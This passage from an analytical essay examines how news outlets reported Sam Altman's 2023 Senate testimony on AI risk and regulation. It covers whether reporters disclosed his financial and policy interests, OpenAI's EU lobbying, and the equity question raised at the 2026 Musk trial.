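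These rows don't form a trend. CARMA's chief executives include the heads of banks and retailers that only use AI, and 11% of its coverage of chief executives in 2026 concerned layoffs. Barakat's 67% includes anyone who works in commercial technology, however junior.

A high percentage doesn't prove overrepresentation either. A story about OpenAI's new product will naturally quote someone from OpenAI, and nobody has established what share would be right. The study of academics comes closest to a fair test because it has a benchmark. It found that academics with industry ties received about three and a half times their share of citations, which is fairly strong evidence that British and American newsrooms favoured people close to the industry, at least until 2019.

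None of these researchers counted warnings about catastrophe separately, so their figures treat an executive announcing a new chatbot the same as one predicting human extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that research on AI news rarely examines risks in depth. Their study sorted the harms reported in six countries' news, but not the people who described them. Sanchis found that coverage featuring chief executives was more favourable to AI than coverage featuring any other group, so most of what chief executives say in the news is probably not a warning.

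Executives who are often quoted are not necessarily believed. CARMA surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries about whom they trusted when forming an opinion on AI. Academics came first and chief executives were among the least trusted, which fits the American polls on individual AI leaders. A reader may see Altman's name every week and discount everything he says, or may absorb the idea that AI is dangerous but forget who suggested it.

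Most importantly, none of the counts recorded whether a story disclosed the speaker's conflict of interest. A newspaper that quoted executives in 20% of its AI stories and never mentioned their stakes would look better in a source count than one that quoted them in 67% and explained their stakes every time, but its readers would be worse informed.

### A count of disclosures

A better study would start from the executives' warnings. Researchers could list the heads of the main developers, collect every story in perhaps 20 outlets that quotes one of them on catastrophic risk, and draw a random sample. For each story in the sample, they would answer the six questions already listed, from how the reporter identifies the speaker to which frame dominates.

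The sample need not be enormous. To estimate the share of stories with a disclosure to within 5 percentage points, at the usual 95% level of confidence, researchers need about 385 stories:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

The two 0.5s come from assuming that half the stories contain a disclosure, the proportion that requires the largest sample. Comparing two kinds of outlet requires more stories. If 20% of stories from one kind and 30% from the other contained a disclosure, researchers would need about 290 stories from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

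Finding enough articles would be easier than getting their full text. Allaham and his co-authors found 178,172 suitable web addresses but retrieved only 31,252 articles, because the rest were no longer available or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. An article that is cut off early can appear to lack a disclosure that the full version contains. A newspaper database like the one the German team used would largely avoid this problem.

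The researchers would also need firm rules about what counts as a disclosure, for instance whether it is enough for a story to give only a company's valuation. Two people should classify the same stories separately and publish how often they agreed. The researchers should also treat copies of one news agency story as a single decision by a reporter, while noting how many outlets ran it and whether any cut the disclosure.

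A comparison group would help to interpret the result. If reporters disclosed an AI executive's stake in 15% of stories, that might be no worse than their record with the heads of drug companies or banks. The researchers could also compare coverage of the same executive's warnings and boasts, since reporters may mention a funding round beside a boast but leave it out beside a warning.

### Newsrooms' own ties to AI companies

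Many news organisations already have a routine for disclosing their own conflicts of interest. The Associated Press formed a partnership with OpenAI, and Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, News Corp, *The Atlantic*, Vox Media, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* have since signed agreements with the company. Such deals typically let a developer use a publisher's articles in return for money, technology or links.

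The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in 2025 it licensed its work to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The Nation (2026) reported and applauded a speech in which the newspaper's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, said the *Times* had spent $20 million on lawsuits against AI companies. In the speech, *Why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*, he accused the companies of trying to "permanently dismantle the rights" that give publishers control over their work. He also acknowledged that established businesses, including a 175-year-old newspaper, have a tradition of complaining about new technology.

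Some news outlets are tied to AI developers through their owners. Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post* and founded Amazon. Marc Benioff owns *Time* and runs the software company Salesforce. Both companies have invested in Anthropic. Owners with such holdings gain when Anthropic's value rises, whether or not they ever discuss it with the newsroom.

The usual disclosures are short and nearly identical from story to story. In articles about OpenAI, the *Times* often notes in parentheses that it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and that the companies deny the claims. The Associated Press notes that it has a licensing and technology agreement giving OpenAI access to part of its text archive. Vox also states in its notice that its reporting remains editorially independent.

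These sentences can be routine because the tie seldom changes, so an editor can paste in the same wording whenever the company's name comes up. Readers can learn from them why the outlet might be friendly or hostile to a developer. A publisher with a licensing deal has a reason to want the developer to stay in business, while a publisher in a lawsuit against the developer has a reason to want a large payment. Readers can't tell from the deal or the lawsuit how a particular reporter will treat a warning.

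Newspapers have a standard sentence for disclosing their own lawsuits, but they seem to have none for disclosing a speaker's interest. A reader can therefore finish a story about Altman's fears knowing that the newspaper is suing his company, but not what he or the company might gain from those fears. The codes supply no wording, so each reporter has to decide whether the stake is relevant, find out what it is and fit it into the story. A reporter may also worry that mentioning the stake will sound like an accusation, which the lawsuit notice avoids largely because readers see it every time.

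An equivalent notice is easy to write, since an executive's shareholding, the company's fundraising and its position on a bill fit into about 15 words. It would go out of date faster than a notice about a lawsuit, and readers might stop noticing it, as they may have with the parentheses about copyright. A private company may refuse to say what its executives own, but the reporter could then report the refusal. An editor wouldn't need many such notices, because Musk, Altman and Amodei alone had 75% of the coverage of leading AI figures in CARMA's count for early 2026. Three sentences, checked whenever a company raises money or takes a position on a bill, would apply to most of that coverage.

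## Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony as it was reported

Sam Altman testified to Congress for the first time on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He both warned about the technology and proposed rules for it, so readers needed to know how those rules might benefit OpenAI. Reporters handled that question very differently, even when they quoted the same few sentences.

### The hearing and the dinner

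Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee that called the hearing. Altman represented OpenAI, and chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery represented IBM. The third witness was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies but was best known for criticising current AI technology.

Altman gave the warning that made the headlines only after Blumenthal and Marcus pressed him. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows Blumenthal reading out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked for his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment wasn't Altman's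 worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", adding that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

Later John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman had three ready:

- a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away
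- safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers
- audits by independent experts, who would say whether a model met the standards

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, to laughter, and offered to recommend other people. He also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI.

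Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that Congress could set the licensing threshold by the computing power that goes into a model, which would be easiest, or by what the model can do, which he preferred. He said a model that could help create new biological agents would need a licence. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for more powerful future systems, not current ones, so by his account the requirement would not have applied to ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

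Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman named two dangers, America falling behind China and a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus added regulatory capture. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they watch, and asked why Congress shouldn't let people sue instead. The main objection to Altman's plan was therefore on the record, partly in his own words, when the hearing closed at 12:54 p.m.

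The evening before he testified, Altman had dinner with about 60 members of the House of Representatives. He had ChatGPT write a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts. A guest told CNN (2023) that the lawmakers were "riveted". Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes Silicon Valley, told CNN that Altman's most helpful contribution had been "ramping down the hype", because he had described AI as a tool that helps with tasks. By these accounts, Altman did not promote his product at the dinner by making it sound terrifying.

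### One agency story in three versions

The Associated Press sent out its story during the hearing and kept rewriting it. Fortune's copy of the early version, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023), is timestamped 9:57 a.m. The hearing was due to start at ten, but the text already quotes Blumenthal's opening, so someone must have updated the story without changing the timestamp.

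O'Brien identified Altman in the first sentence as head of the company that makes ChatGPT. In the ninth paragraph he reported that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was using its technology in its own products, and he then turned to the dinner. He listed Marcus as an upcoming witness and quoted no critic. Readers could tell that a lot of money depended on OpenAI, but O'Brien didn't connect the money with Altman's call for regulation. He could hardly have analysed the licensing plan, since Altman hadn't yet given Kennedy his list.

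In the next version, published as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023), the AP had added mentions of the licensing agency and of OpenAI's change from a nonprofit research lab into a business. It also reported that Altman "mostly avoided specifics" when senators pressed him on his worst fear. This is useful because readers can learn almost nothing from "it can go quite wrong" about what might happen or how likely it is. The AP attributed the senators' politeness partly to their interest in "seeking Altman's expertise".

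The fullest version, The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), introduced a critic in its thirteenth paragraph. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected to the "science fiction trope" of super-powerful AI and called the fear "very unfounded" and a distraction from present harms. Because he addressed the claim itself, not Altman's motives, his remark counts as a check, though a weak one. He had an interest too, as a former Biden official who had helped write the administration's plan for an AI bill of rights, and the AP reported that background.

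A newspaper that ran the early version of the AP story gave its readers Altman's warning without any of the dissent that appeared in the later version. Any assessment of how "the AP story" handled Altman therefore has to specify which version it means.

### The warning in the headline

Television news sites were less careful than the agency. The headline of CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) led with the danger that AI could "go quite wrong". CBS named Altman's company and said that investors were pouring billions into AI, but didn't discuss what OpenAI might gain from his proposals. CNN's news report didn't mention Microsoft's stake. It called Altman a face of the new AI products and reported that he presented himself as mindful of the risks. This portrayal leans towards the candor frame.

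CBS also made a mistake more harmful than a missing disclosure. It reported that Altman and Marcus both supported regulation, which could include making companies publish their models and the underlying data. At the hearing, Marcus and Montgomery asked for openness about training data, but Altman never did. CBS's readers could easily have concluded that he had accepted one of the rules he was avoiding.

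The *New York Times* report by Kang (2023), *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges A.I. Regulation in Senate Hearing*, opened by contrasting this hearing with the hostile ones that Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had faced. Kang called the appearance Altman's "christening as the leading figure in A.I." and noted that he had swapped his usual sweater for a blue suit. Her second paragraph made clear that Altman's company was building the technology, along with Google and Microsoft. The opening presented Altman as a new authority being welcomed to Washington, which was a fair description of the mood because the senators were friendly to him.

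In the copy published by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, Kang also wrote that Altman was echoing Marcus in proposing an agency. The transcript mostly supports her. Altman had mentioned licensing in his opening statement, but Marcus was the first witness to call for a new agency.

### Reports that brought in the money or the motive

GeekWire (2023), a Seattle technology news site, mentioned Microsoft's stake in OpenAI in its first sentence. In the eighth paragraph it quoted Marcus, who had told the senators that OpenAI was "largely beholden to Microsoft" and that the two companies' competition with Google over search had pushed Google to rush out products. It then quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had told CNBC that his company's interest in OpenAI was "noncontrolling". GeekWire probably chose this angle because Microsoft is a local company, but no other early report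 mentioned the financial interest so near the top.

GeekWire used the stake to question whether OpenAI could stay true to its nonprofit mission, but didn't ask what a licensing system would do for either company. Although the story was about OpenAI's conflict of interest, it ended with a summary of Altman's opening statement written by OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT. GeekWire clearly labelled the summary, which mentioned the company's "robust safety measures".

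The *Washington Post* came closest to stating the policy interest on the day. In *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’*, Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus began with Altman's "sobering account" of the dangers, then added in the fourth paragraph that OpenAI would nevertheless go on releasing its technology. They called his private meetings with politicians a "charm offensive". They also reported that he had sidestepped calls to disclose training data and had not promised Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, as she wanted, that OpenAI wouldn't train models on artists' copyrighted work without their consent. Asked whether chatbots might one day carry advertising, he had said, "I wouldn't say never."

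A list like that is useful because it lets readers compare the rules an executive requests with the rules that would burden the company. But it started in the twenty-ninth paragraph, and Marcus's criticism of the money started in the twenty-fifth. Editors who shorten a syndicated story usually cut from the end, so these were the parts that readers of other newspapers were most likely to miss.

Axios (2023) used much less space but followed each theme of the hearing with a line headed "reality check". In one, it observed that AI companies say they want smart regulation while their business side moves as fast as it can. Under liability, it wrote that there was "no way" Altman would accept total legal responsibility, which was a plausible guess about his views.

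Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* was the clearest example of coverage that treated the testimony as lobbying. It called Altman's request "a smart maneuver", since a company that expects regulation may as well welcome and help shape it. It mentioned the private dinner and judged that Altman had "won the day". It also raised a substantive objection to his plan, that licensing AI models might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of computer code as speech. But it didn't mention OpenAI's investors, and the only outsiders it quoted were two journalists commenting on how gently the senators had treated him. The article described Altman's tactics in detail but gave readers almost no help in judging whether he was right.

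None of these early reports by the AP, CNN, CBS, GeekWire, the *Post*, Axios and Quartz explained that licensing might burden OpenAI's smaller rivals more than OpenAI. They also left out the remark about extinction that Blumenthal read aloud, which was far stronger than anything Altman volunteered that day.

### Columnists and follow-up reports

By the end of the week, other writers had supplied much of the missing context. In *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief's pledge to work on guardrails?*, a column for Bloomberg Opinion, Olson (2023) described the testimony as "a master class in wooing policymakers". She argued that Altman might drop his support for regulation if it got in his way, just as he had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and later turned it into a for-profit company with close ties to Microsoft. By May 2025, Altman was again before the Senate, warning against rules that would hold America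 back, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (2025).

Olson's better argument was that Altman risked little by asking for regulation. Congress had failed for years to pass a federal privacy law or create a regulator for social media, so Altman could tell senators whatever they wanted to hear because they probably wouldn't act on it. A request for regulation is a statement against interest only if there is some chance of getting the regulation. If that chance is small, a company that dreads rules can ask for them with almost as little risk as one that wants them, and readers can't learn much from the request about which kind of company is making it.

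Olson did not object to the proposal itself, and called a licensing agency "not a bad idea at all". For a view from outside OpenAI, she cited Margaret Mitchell, who doubted that Altman would support every kind of evaluation. Olson explained that serious evaluation would mean examining the training data, which OpenAI had refused to disclose. Although the column was about Altman's interests, it did not mention Mitchell's. It introduced her only as a researcher, but she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which could gain or lose from the same rules.

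CNN shows the division between news and commentary most clearly, because it published both. Its news report did not mention OpenAI's stake. Its analysis, *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023), covered Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and Marcus's warning of regulatory capture. Fung praised Altman's "candor and openness" but thought he might have manoeuvred himself into a privileged position to influence the rules for his own products. He also quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who objected that Altman had been able to put on "a magic show" for his future regulators at the dinner.

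The specific policy interest finally appeared in a news report when CNBC (2023) interviewed experts who had not been at the hearing. CNBC wrote that an agency of the kind Altman wanted could "entrench incumbents". Ravit Dotan, who worked on AI ethics at a university and at an AI start-up, said smaller companies worried about rules that only big companies could handle. Meredith Broussard of New York University said Facebook had for years called for regulation and then lobbied against it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, compared some of the lawmakers' praise to "celebrity worship". CNBC stated Mitchell's job at Hugging Face and Dotan's at the start-up. It asked OpenAI for comment but did not immediately receive one.

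Critics sometimes exaggerated what was said at the hearing. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new system. Olson's column described this as an offer that Altman declined, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told CNBC that telling a witness he should be in charge of an agency was "not an accountability posture". Fung quoted Blumenthal as saying "responsible good guys such as our representative in this industry", which sounds like a compliment to Altman. The official transcript has "such as are represented in this industry", which doesn't single anyone out.

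Thorough disclosure of sources' ties can also do little to help readers. In *Sam Altman, the AI executive with an eye on the risks*, a Financial Times profile published that week, Waters and Murgia quoted OpenAI's chief operating officer, an investor in OpenAI, the founder of a company backed by Altman's start-up incubator, and an educator who had worked with OpenAI. The educator said Altman's concern was "not an act". The profile disclosed all these ties but quoted no critic.

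On 7 June, three weeks after the hearing, The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) described "a lobbying blitz" in which Altman had talked about AI with at least 100 members of Congress. It put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion and reported that the two companies had coordinated their messages before a White House meeting. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, explained that licensing and testing could favour established companies such as Altman's. The article ended with her comment, "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder."

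The table compares the main texts on five of the six questions. It leaves out the first because all these writers identified Altman as the head of OpenAI.

| Report | Financial interest | Policy interest | First quotation from someone without OpenAI's stake in the rules | Check on the warning | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien (early AP) | As background | No | Senators only | None | Candor |
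| The Christian Science Monitor (late AP) | As background | No | Expert in paragraph 13 | An expert's opinion | Mixed |
| GeekWire | First sentence | No | Marcus in paragraph 8 | None | Mixed |
| Zakrzewski and colleagues | Through Marcus | Partly, in the rules Altman avoided | Marcus in paragraph 24 | None | Mixed |
| Quartz | No | Yes | Journalists, on tone only | None | Lobbying |
| Olson | Yes | Yes | Marcus in paragraph 8 | None | Lobbying |

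Writers covering the testimony checked almost none of Altman's claims, partly because he was vague. But they also didn't test one of his firmer claims, that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was more truthful and better at refusing harmful requests than any comparable model in wide use.

### Will Oremus and the "hero pose"

Will Oremus, who co-wrote the *Post*'s story, made the most detailed criticism of the coverage in a discussion with Brooke Gladstone on the public radio programme *On the Media*. The transcript is titled *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*.

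Oremus thought the senators had treated Altman much more like an independent expert than like the social media executives they had questioned angrily. Congress holds many quiet hearings at which such experts explain a subject to lawmakers. But Altman was not independent. No company had done more than OpenAI to push this kind of AI, and by releasing ChatGPT it had forced Google and Microsoft to respond. When Gladstone brought up Kennedy's question, Oremus wondered whether it still counts as regulatory capture if "they just hand you the keys".

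He then looked at which rules Altman had welcomed. Altman was happy with licensing, but Oremus named three areas in which he was not inviting the government in:

- On copyright, Blackburn had asked about training a model on the country singer Garth Brooks's songs. Altman played the concern down, Oremus said, without admitting that OpenAI had already trained models on copyrighted work.
- On training data, Marcus had asked repeatedly for disclosure, so that researchers could look for bias. Altman sidestepped this.
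- On liability, Oremus said Altman didn't think AI companies should be responsible when their models steer somebody wrong.

He argued that a week of news in which Altman says his technology could destroy the world, and then offers to help prevent it, is "a hero pose for him". Gladstone had just called the hearing one of the best AI marketing campaigns ever. His argument joins the candor and publicity frames, which reporters usually keep apart. A reader who accepts the candor frame believes both that Altman is honest and that his product is enormously powerful, so a story that presents him as candid also advertises the product.

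Oremus said it would be foolish to rule out serious harm from a very capable AI someday, but he worried that focusing on how smart AI might become distracts from how badly it can perform now, when companies are already using it for medical questions or in place of staff. He also regretted that the Senate hadn't invited the former Google researchers who had warned early about bias and energy use in large language models. Reporters did slightly better than the senators, since their coverage included Bender and Mitchell, who had both worked on the paper he was referring to.

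The hearing transcript supports much of this, but not all. Altman told Blackburn that creators deserve control over their work, but did not give her the commitment she asked for. Marcus complained that only Altman knew what GPT-4's training data contained, and Altman did not respond. Oremus went too far on liability, which Altman was vague about but did not reject. Altman told Lindsey Graham of South Carolina that companies should have "clear responsibility", and he didn't claim the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. When Hawley suggested a broad new right to sue, Altman said he thought people could sue already and that clearer laws would "definitely" be good, but he never endorsed Hawley's plan.

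Oremus also said that the hearing had concentrated on speculative, far-off harms. But Marcus, who was testifying alongside Altman, remarked near the end that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that most of the time had gone to current risks, which he thought appropriate. The senators had asked about elections, songwriters, local newspapers, privacy and children. Oremus's complaint fits the headlines, including the one on his own story, much better than it fits the hearing.

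### The case for the straight report

A reporter who wrote only that the head of OpenAI had asked Congress to license his company could defend that story well, because the request was newsworthy. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". GZERO Media's *Altman to Congress* likewise called it rare for the head of a leading technology firm to ask for more regulation.

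Quartz and Broussard disagreed, and they were right that technology companies had made general calls for regulation before, but Altman's was more specific than most. When Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, Altman said under oath that it clearly should, which gave opponents a statement they could quote for years.

Marcus, who had no post at OpenAI and was its harshest critic in the room, also supported the proposal. He told the senators that humanity had "taken a back seat" at the company. Yet he wanted a cabinet-level agency for AI, and when Graham asked him about a nimble regulator, he answered, "Absolutely." Marcus, who sat next to Altman, also said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. Marcus had interests of his own, including a reputation as a sceptic, but they gave him different incentives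 from Altman's, so their agreement is better evidence for the idea than agreement between two executives would be. IBM opposed a new agency, so not every large company wanted licensing.

That agreement is a good reason not to report the plan as a mere lobbying trick, though it was narrower than it looked. AP accurately reported in its late version that Altman and Marcus both called for an AI regulator. But Marcus wanted a safety review before companies released a product to 100 million people, and outside inspection of the training data. His rules would have applied to products like ChatGPT, whereas Altman had told Hirono that his licence was for future systems. Readers who heard only that the executive and the critic agreed would have missed the part of the argument that mattered most to OpenAI's business.

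Reporters could have mentioned OpenAI's interest in regulation without making their stories hostile or longer. The late AP version ran to 20 paragraphs and included Altman's travel plans. One of those paragraphs could have included his remark to Welch about a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company couldn't. Because the remark was Altman's own, reporting it would not have been an accusation.

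## What later reporting found about the testimony

Reporters who covered the hearing on 16 May 2023 could check Altman's statements only against what they could find by that evening. Over the next three years, a records request, a lawsuit and a second Senate hearing produced more information about what OpenAI had asked European officials for, what Altman owned, and how firmly he supported licensing. Some of this information was new, but some had been published before he testified.

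### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

On 20 June 2023, five weeks after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had tried to soften the European Union's draft AI Act. The article drew on documents that *Time* magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

Under the draft, "high risk" AI systems faced the strictest requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system didn't belong in that class just because a customer could use it in a risky way. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels that June, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page White Paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

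Perrigo compared the company's requests with the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023.

| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What the Parliament's text contained |
|---|---|
| No "high risk" label for general-purpose systems by default | No wording that treated them as inherently high risk, and a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
| Removal of an amendment covering AI text or images that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic" | The amendment was gone |
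| Exceptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | An exemption for systems that merely help a person to decide |
| Freedom to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first | Not reported |

The duties for foundation models, powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, included preventing illegal content, assessing risks and disclosing whether the training data contained copyrighted work. A spokesperson told *Time* that OpenAI had supported this late addition. The article calls the Parliament's version the "final text", although it also mentions another round of negotiations to come. The Act became law in 2024.

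"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group. The documents support her, but they don't show that OpenAI's lobbying caused the changes. Microsoft and Google, both far larger than OpenAI in 2022, had also pressed for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, and the Parliament might have settled on the same text without OpenAI's lobbying.

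OpenAI didn't dispute the documents. Its spokesperson said that policymakers had asked for the overview, that the company had commented on a draft that had since changed substantially, and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. It is plausible that policymakers asked for the overview. An unnamed Commission source complained that OpenAI's staff had come to the June meeting worried about overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like", so officials may well have wanted something in writing.

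The article opens with Altman touring world capitals to call for regulation while his company lobbied "behind the scenes". The White Paper predated his Senate testimony by eight months and concerned different systems, though a hurried reader could conclude that he was publicly requesting the same rules he was fighting in private at the time. Altman told the Senate that his proposed licence was for more powerful future models, while OpenAI's staff told Brussels that the models it was already selling shouldn't face the heaviest duties. The two positions are consistent, and they are more informative than a charge of hypocrisy because they show that OpenAI favoured strict rules for products it hadn't built yet and lighter ones for products that earned it money.

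Altman had also criticised the Act openly. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, then said it had no plans to leave. So the press already knew that he disliked parts of the law, and the documents showed which ones.

The White Paper weakens OpenAI's case in one respect. It described the company's safety measures at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and appeared to suggest that these measures were a reason not to class its systems as high risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another advocacy group, summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate". He argued that if OpenAI already took these precautions, it should have been willing to let the law require them.

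On the six questions, the article does better than most coverage of the hearing. Perrigo identified OpenAI as the maker of the systems, reported Microsoft's $13 billion investment, and focused on OpenAI's interest in the policy. He also checked OpenAI's March 2023 claim to Commission officials that ChatGPT could be instructed to refuse requests for dangerous information, pointing out that researchers had bypassed such refusals with carefully worded prompts. *Time* published the White Paper in full, so readers could judge it. Chander and Leufer worked for groups that wanted a stricter Act, but they had no stake in OpenAI's revenue. The article does not mention *Time*'s link, through its owner Marc Benioff, to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

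### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

At the hearing, Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." The answer mattered to anyone weighing his warnings, because a chief executive without shares seems to have little to gain from making the product sound powerful.

A person holds equity directly when the shares are in their own name, and indirectly when they own part of a fund or company that owns the shares. Someone with only an indirect stake can truthfully say that they have no shares in their own name, but they still gain when the shares rise in value. Altman's indirect interest came through Y Combinator, a start-up investor that he led until 2019 and that had put money into OpenAI.

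In June 2023, five weeks after the hearing, Altman told a conference in San Francisco that he had no stake in OpenAI. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount through Y Combinator. She wrote that he had given the *New York Times* the same answer in March, two months before he testified. This counts against the idea that he was hiding his Y Combinator interest from the public. It also means he knew about the interest and had a short, accurate way to describe it, which he didn't use under oath.

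Robison explained that Altman had originally gone without shares so that most of the directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board would be independent of the business. Having no direct equity also served a purpose in how he presented himself. When she asked what else he got from the job, Altman listed "impact", a place in interesting conversations and an interesting life, and called these a "selfish benefit". His mentor Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, had told the *Times* that one possible explanation for working without equity was that Altman "likes power". Altman could therefore have an interest in OpenAI's success without owning equity, and Robison reminded her readers that the company could still pursue revenue whatever its chief executive owned.

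In December 2023, Gary Marcus, who had sat beside Altman at the hearing, wrote that the equity answer was "only half the truth". *Y Combinator's Stake in OpenAI (0.6%?)* (2026) quotes his article. Marcus argued in it that Altman should have disclosed the indirect stake, and he guessed that it might be worth tens of millions of dollars. He presented the stake as something he had discovered by "poking around", though Fortune had reported it in June.

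Outsiders can't easily tell who was right about the size of Altman's interest. If Y Combinator owned 0.6% of OpenAI, as the title of that later article tentatively suggests, its holding would have been worth about $160 million at the $27 billion valuation in Robison's headline. Altman would have been entitled to only part of that. But the same 0.6% would be worth $1.6 billion if OpenAI's value rose tenfold and Y Combinator's share wasn't diluted. So even if Altman's interest was immaterial in early 2023 given his wealth, it could become material without his buying anything.

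Later reports continued to repeat Altman's statement that he had no equity in OpenAI. In March 2024, an article about his wealth reported that he had denied owning equity both to Congress and in interviews (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe said that Altman also held none of the profit-participation units that some employees received instead of shares, and that he wouldn't benefit financially from the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had raised $175 million to invest in young AI companies. That September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that Altman denied OpenAI's planned restructuring would make him a large shareholder. Altman later disclosed that he had once had another indirect stake in OpenAI, through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In August 2025, an article that covered his investments in Reddit, Airbnb, Uber and other companies still described him as a chief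 executive with no equity (Fortune, 2025).

### Altman's cross-examination in 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. Musk owned a competing developer, xAI, and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. His lawyer, Steven Molo, therefore had a strong motive to make Altman look dishonest when cross-examining him in Oakland, California, on 12 May 2026.

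Molo challenged the Senate answer, and Altman confirmed that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Because the admission was unwelcome and he made it under oath, it settles that the interest existed, but not what it was worth or whether he had meant to mislead Kennedy.

Four reports on that day's evidence gave readers quite different impressions of the equity question.

| Report | Mentions the 2023 Senate answer? | What it reports about equity |
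|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | No | No direct stake, but an indirect one through Y Combinator |
| Reuters | No | No direct stake |
| The Mendocino Voice | Yes | No equity claimed in 2023, and an indirect interest left undisclosed |
| Tech Brew | Yes | No stake claimed in 2023 "when, it now appears, he did" have one |

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) described the holding most precisely, but it left out the Senate testimony, so its readers couldn't tell why it mattered that the stake was indirect. The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site, covered both the indirect stake and the Senate testimony. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, also explained that the stake was indirect, but its phrase "it now appears" made an old fact sound new.

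None of the four reported that Altman had publicly acknowledged the Y Combinator interest in 2023. He did so at a conference five weeks after giving the Senate a less complete answer. A reader who doesn't know this may think he acknowledged the interest only because of a lawsuit.

Altman told the court that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. His lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. The Senate answer can also be reasonably defended, because Kennedy's question was a casual one about pay, and many people would understand "equity in OpenAI" to mean shares or options in the company. Altman also testified in Oakland that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and had given employees equity interests of his own worth several times as much, which is hard to reconcile with simple greed. Still,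 a fuller answer would have taken perhaps ten more words, and it would have let Kennedy ask about the interest.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had been honest, because the case turned on a deadline. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported. It would be wrong to report that the trial cleared Altman of misleading the Senate or proved that he did.

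### Stakes in OpenAI's business partners

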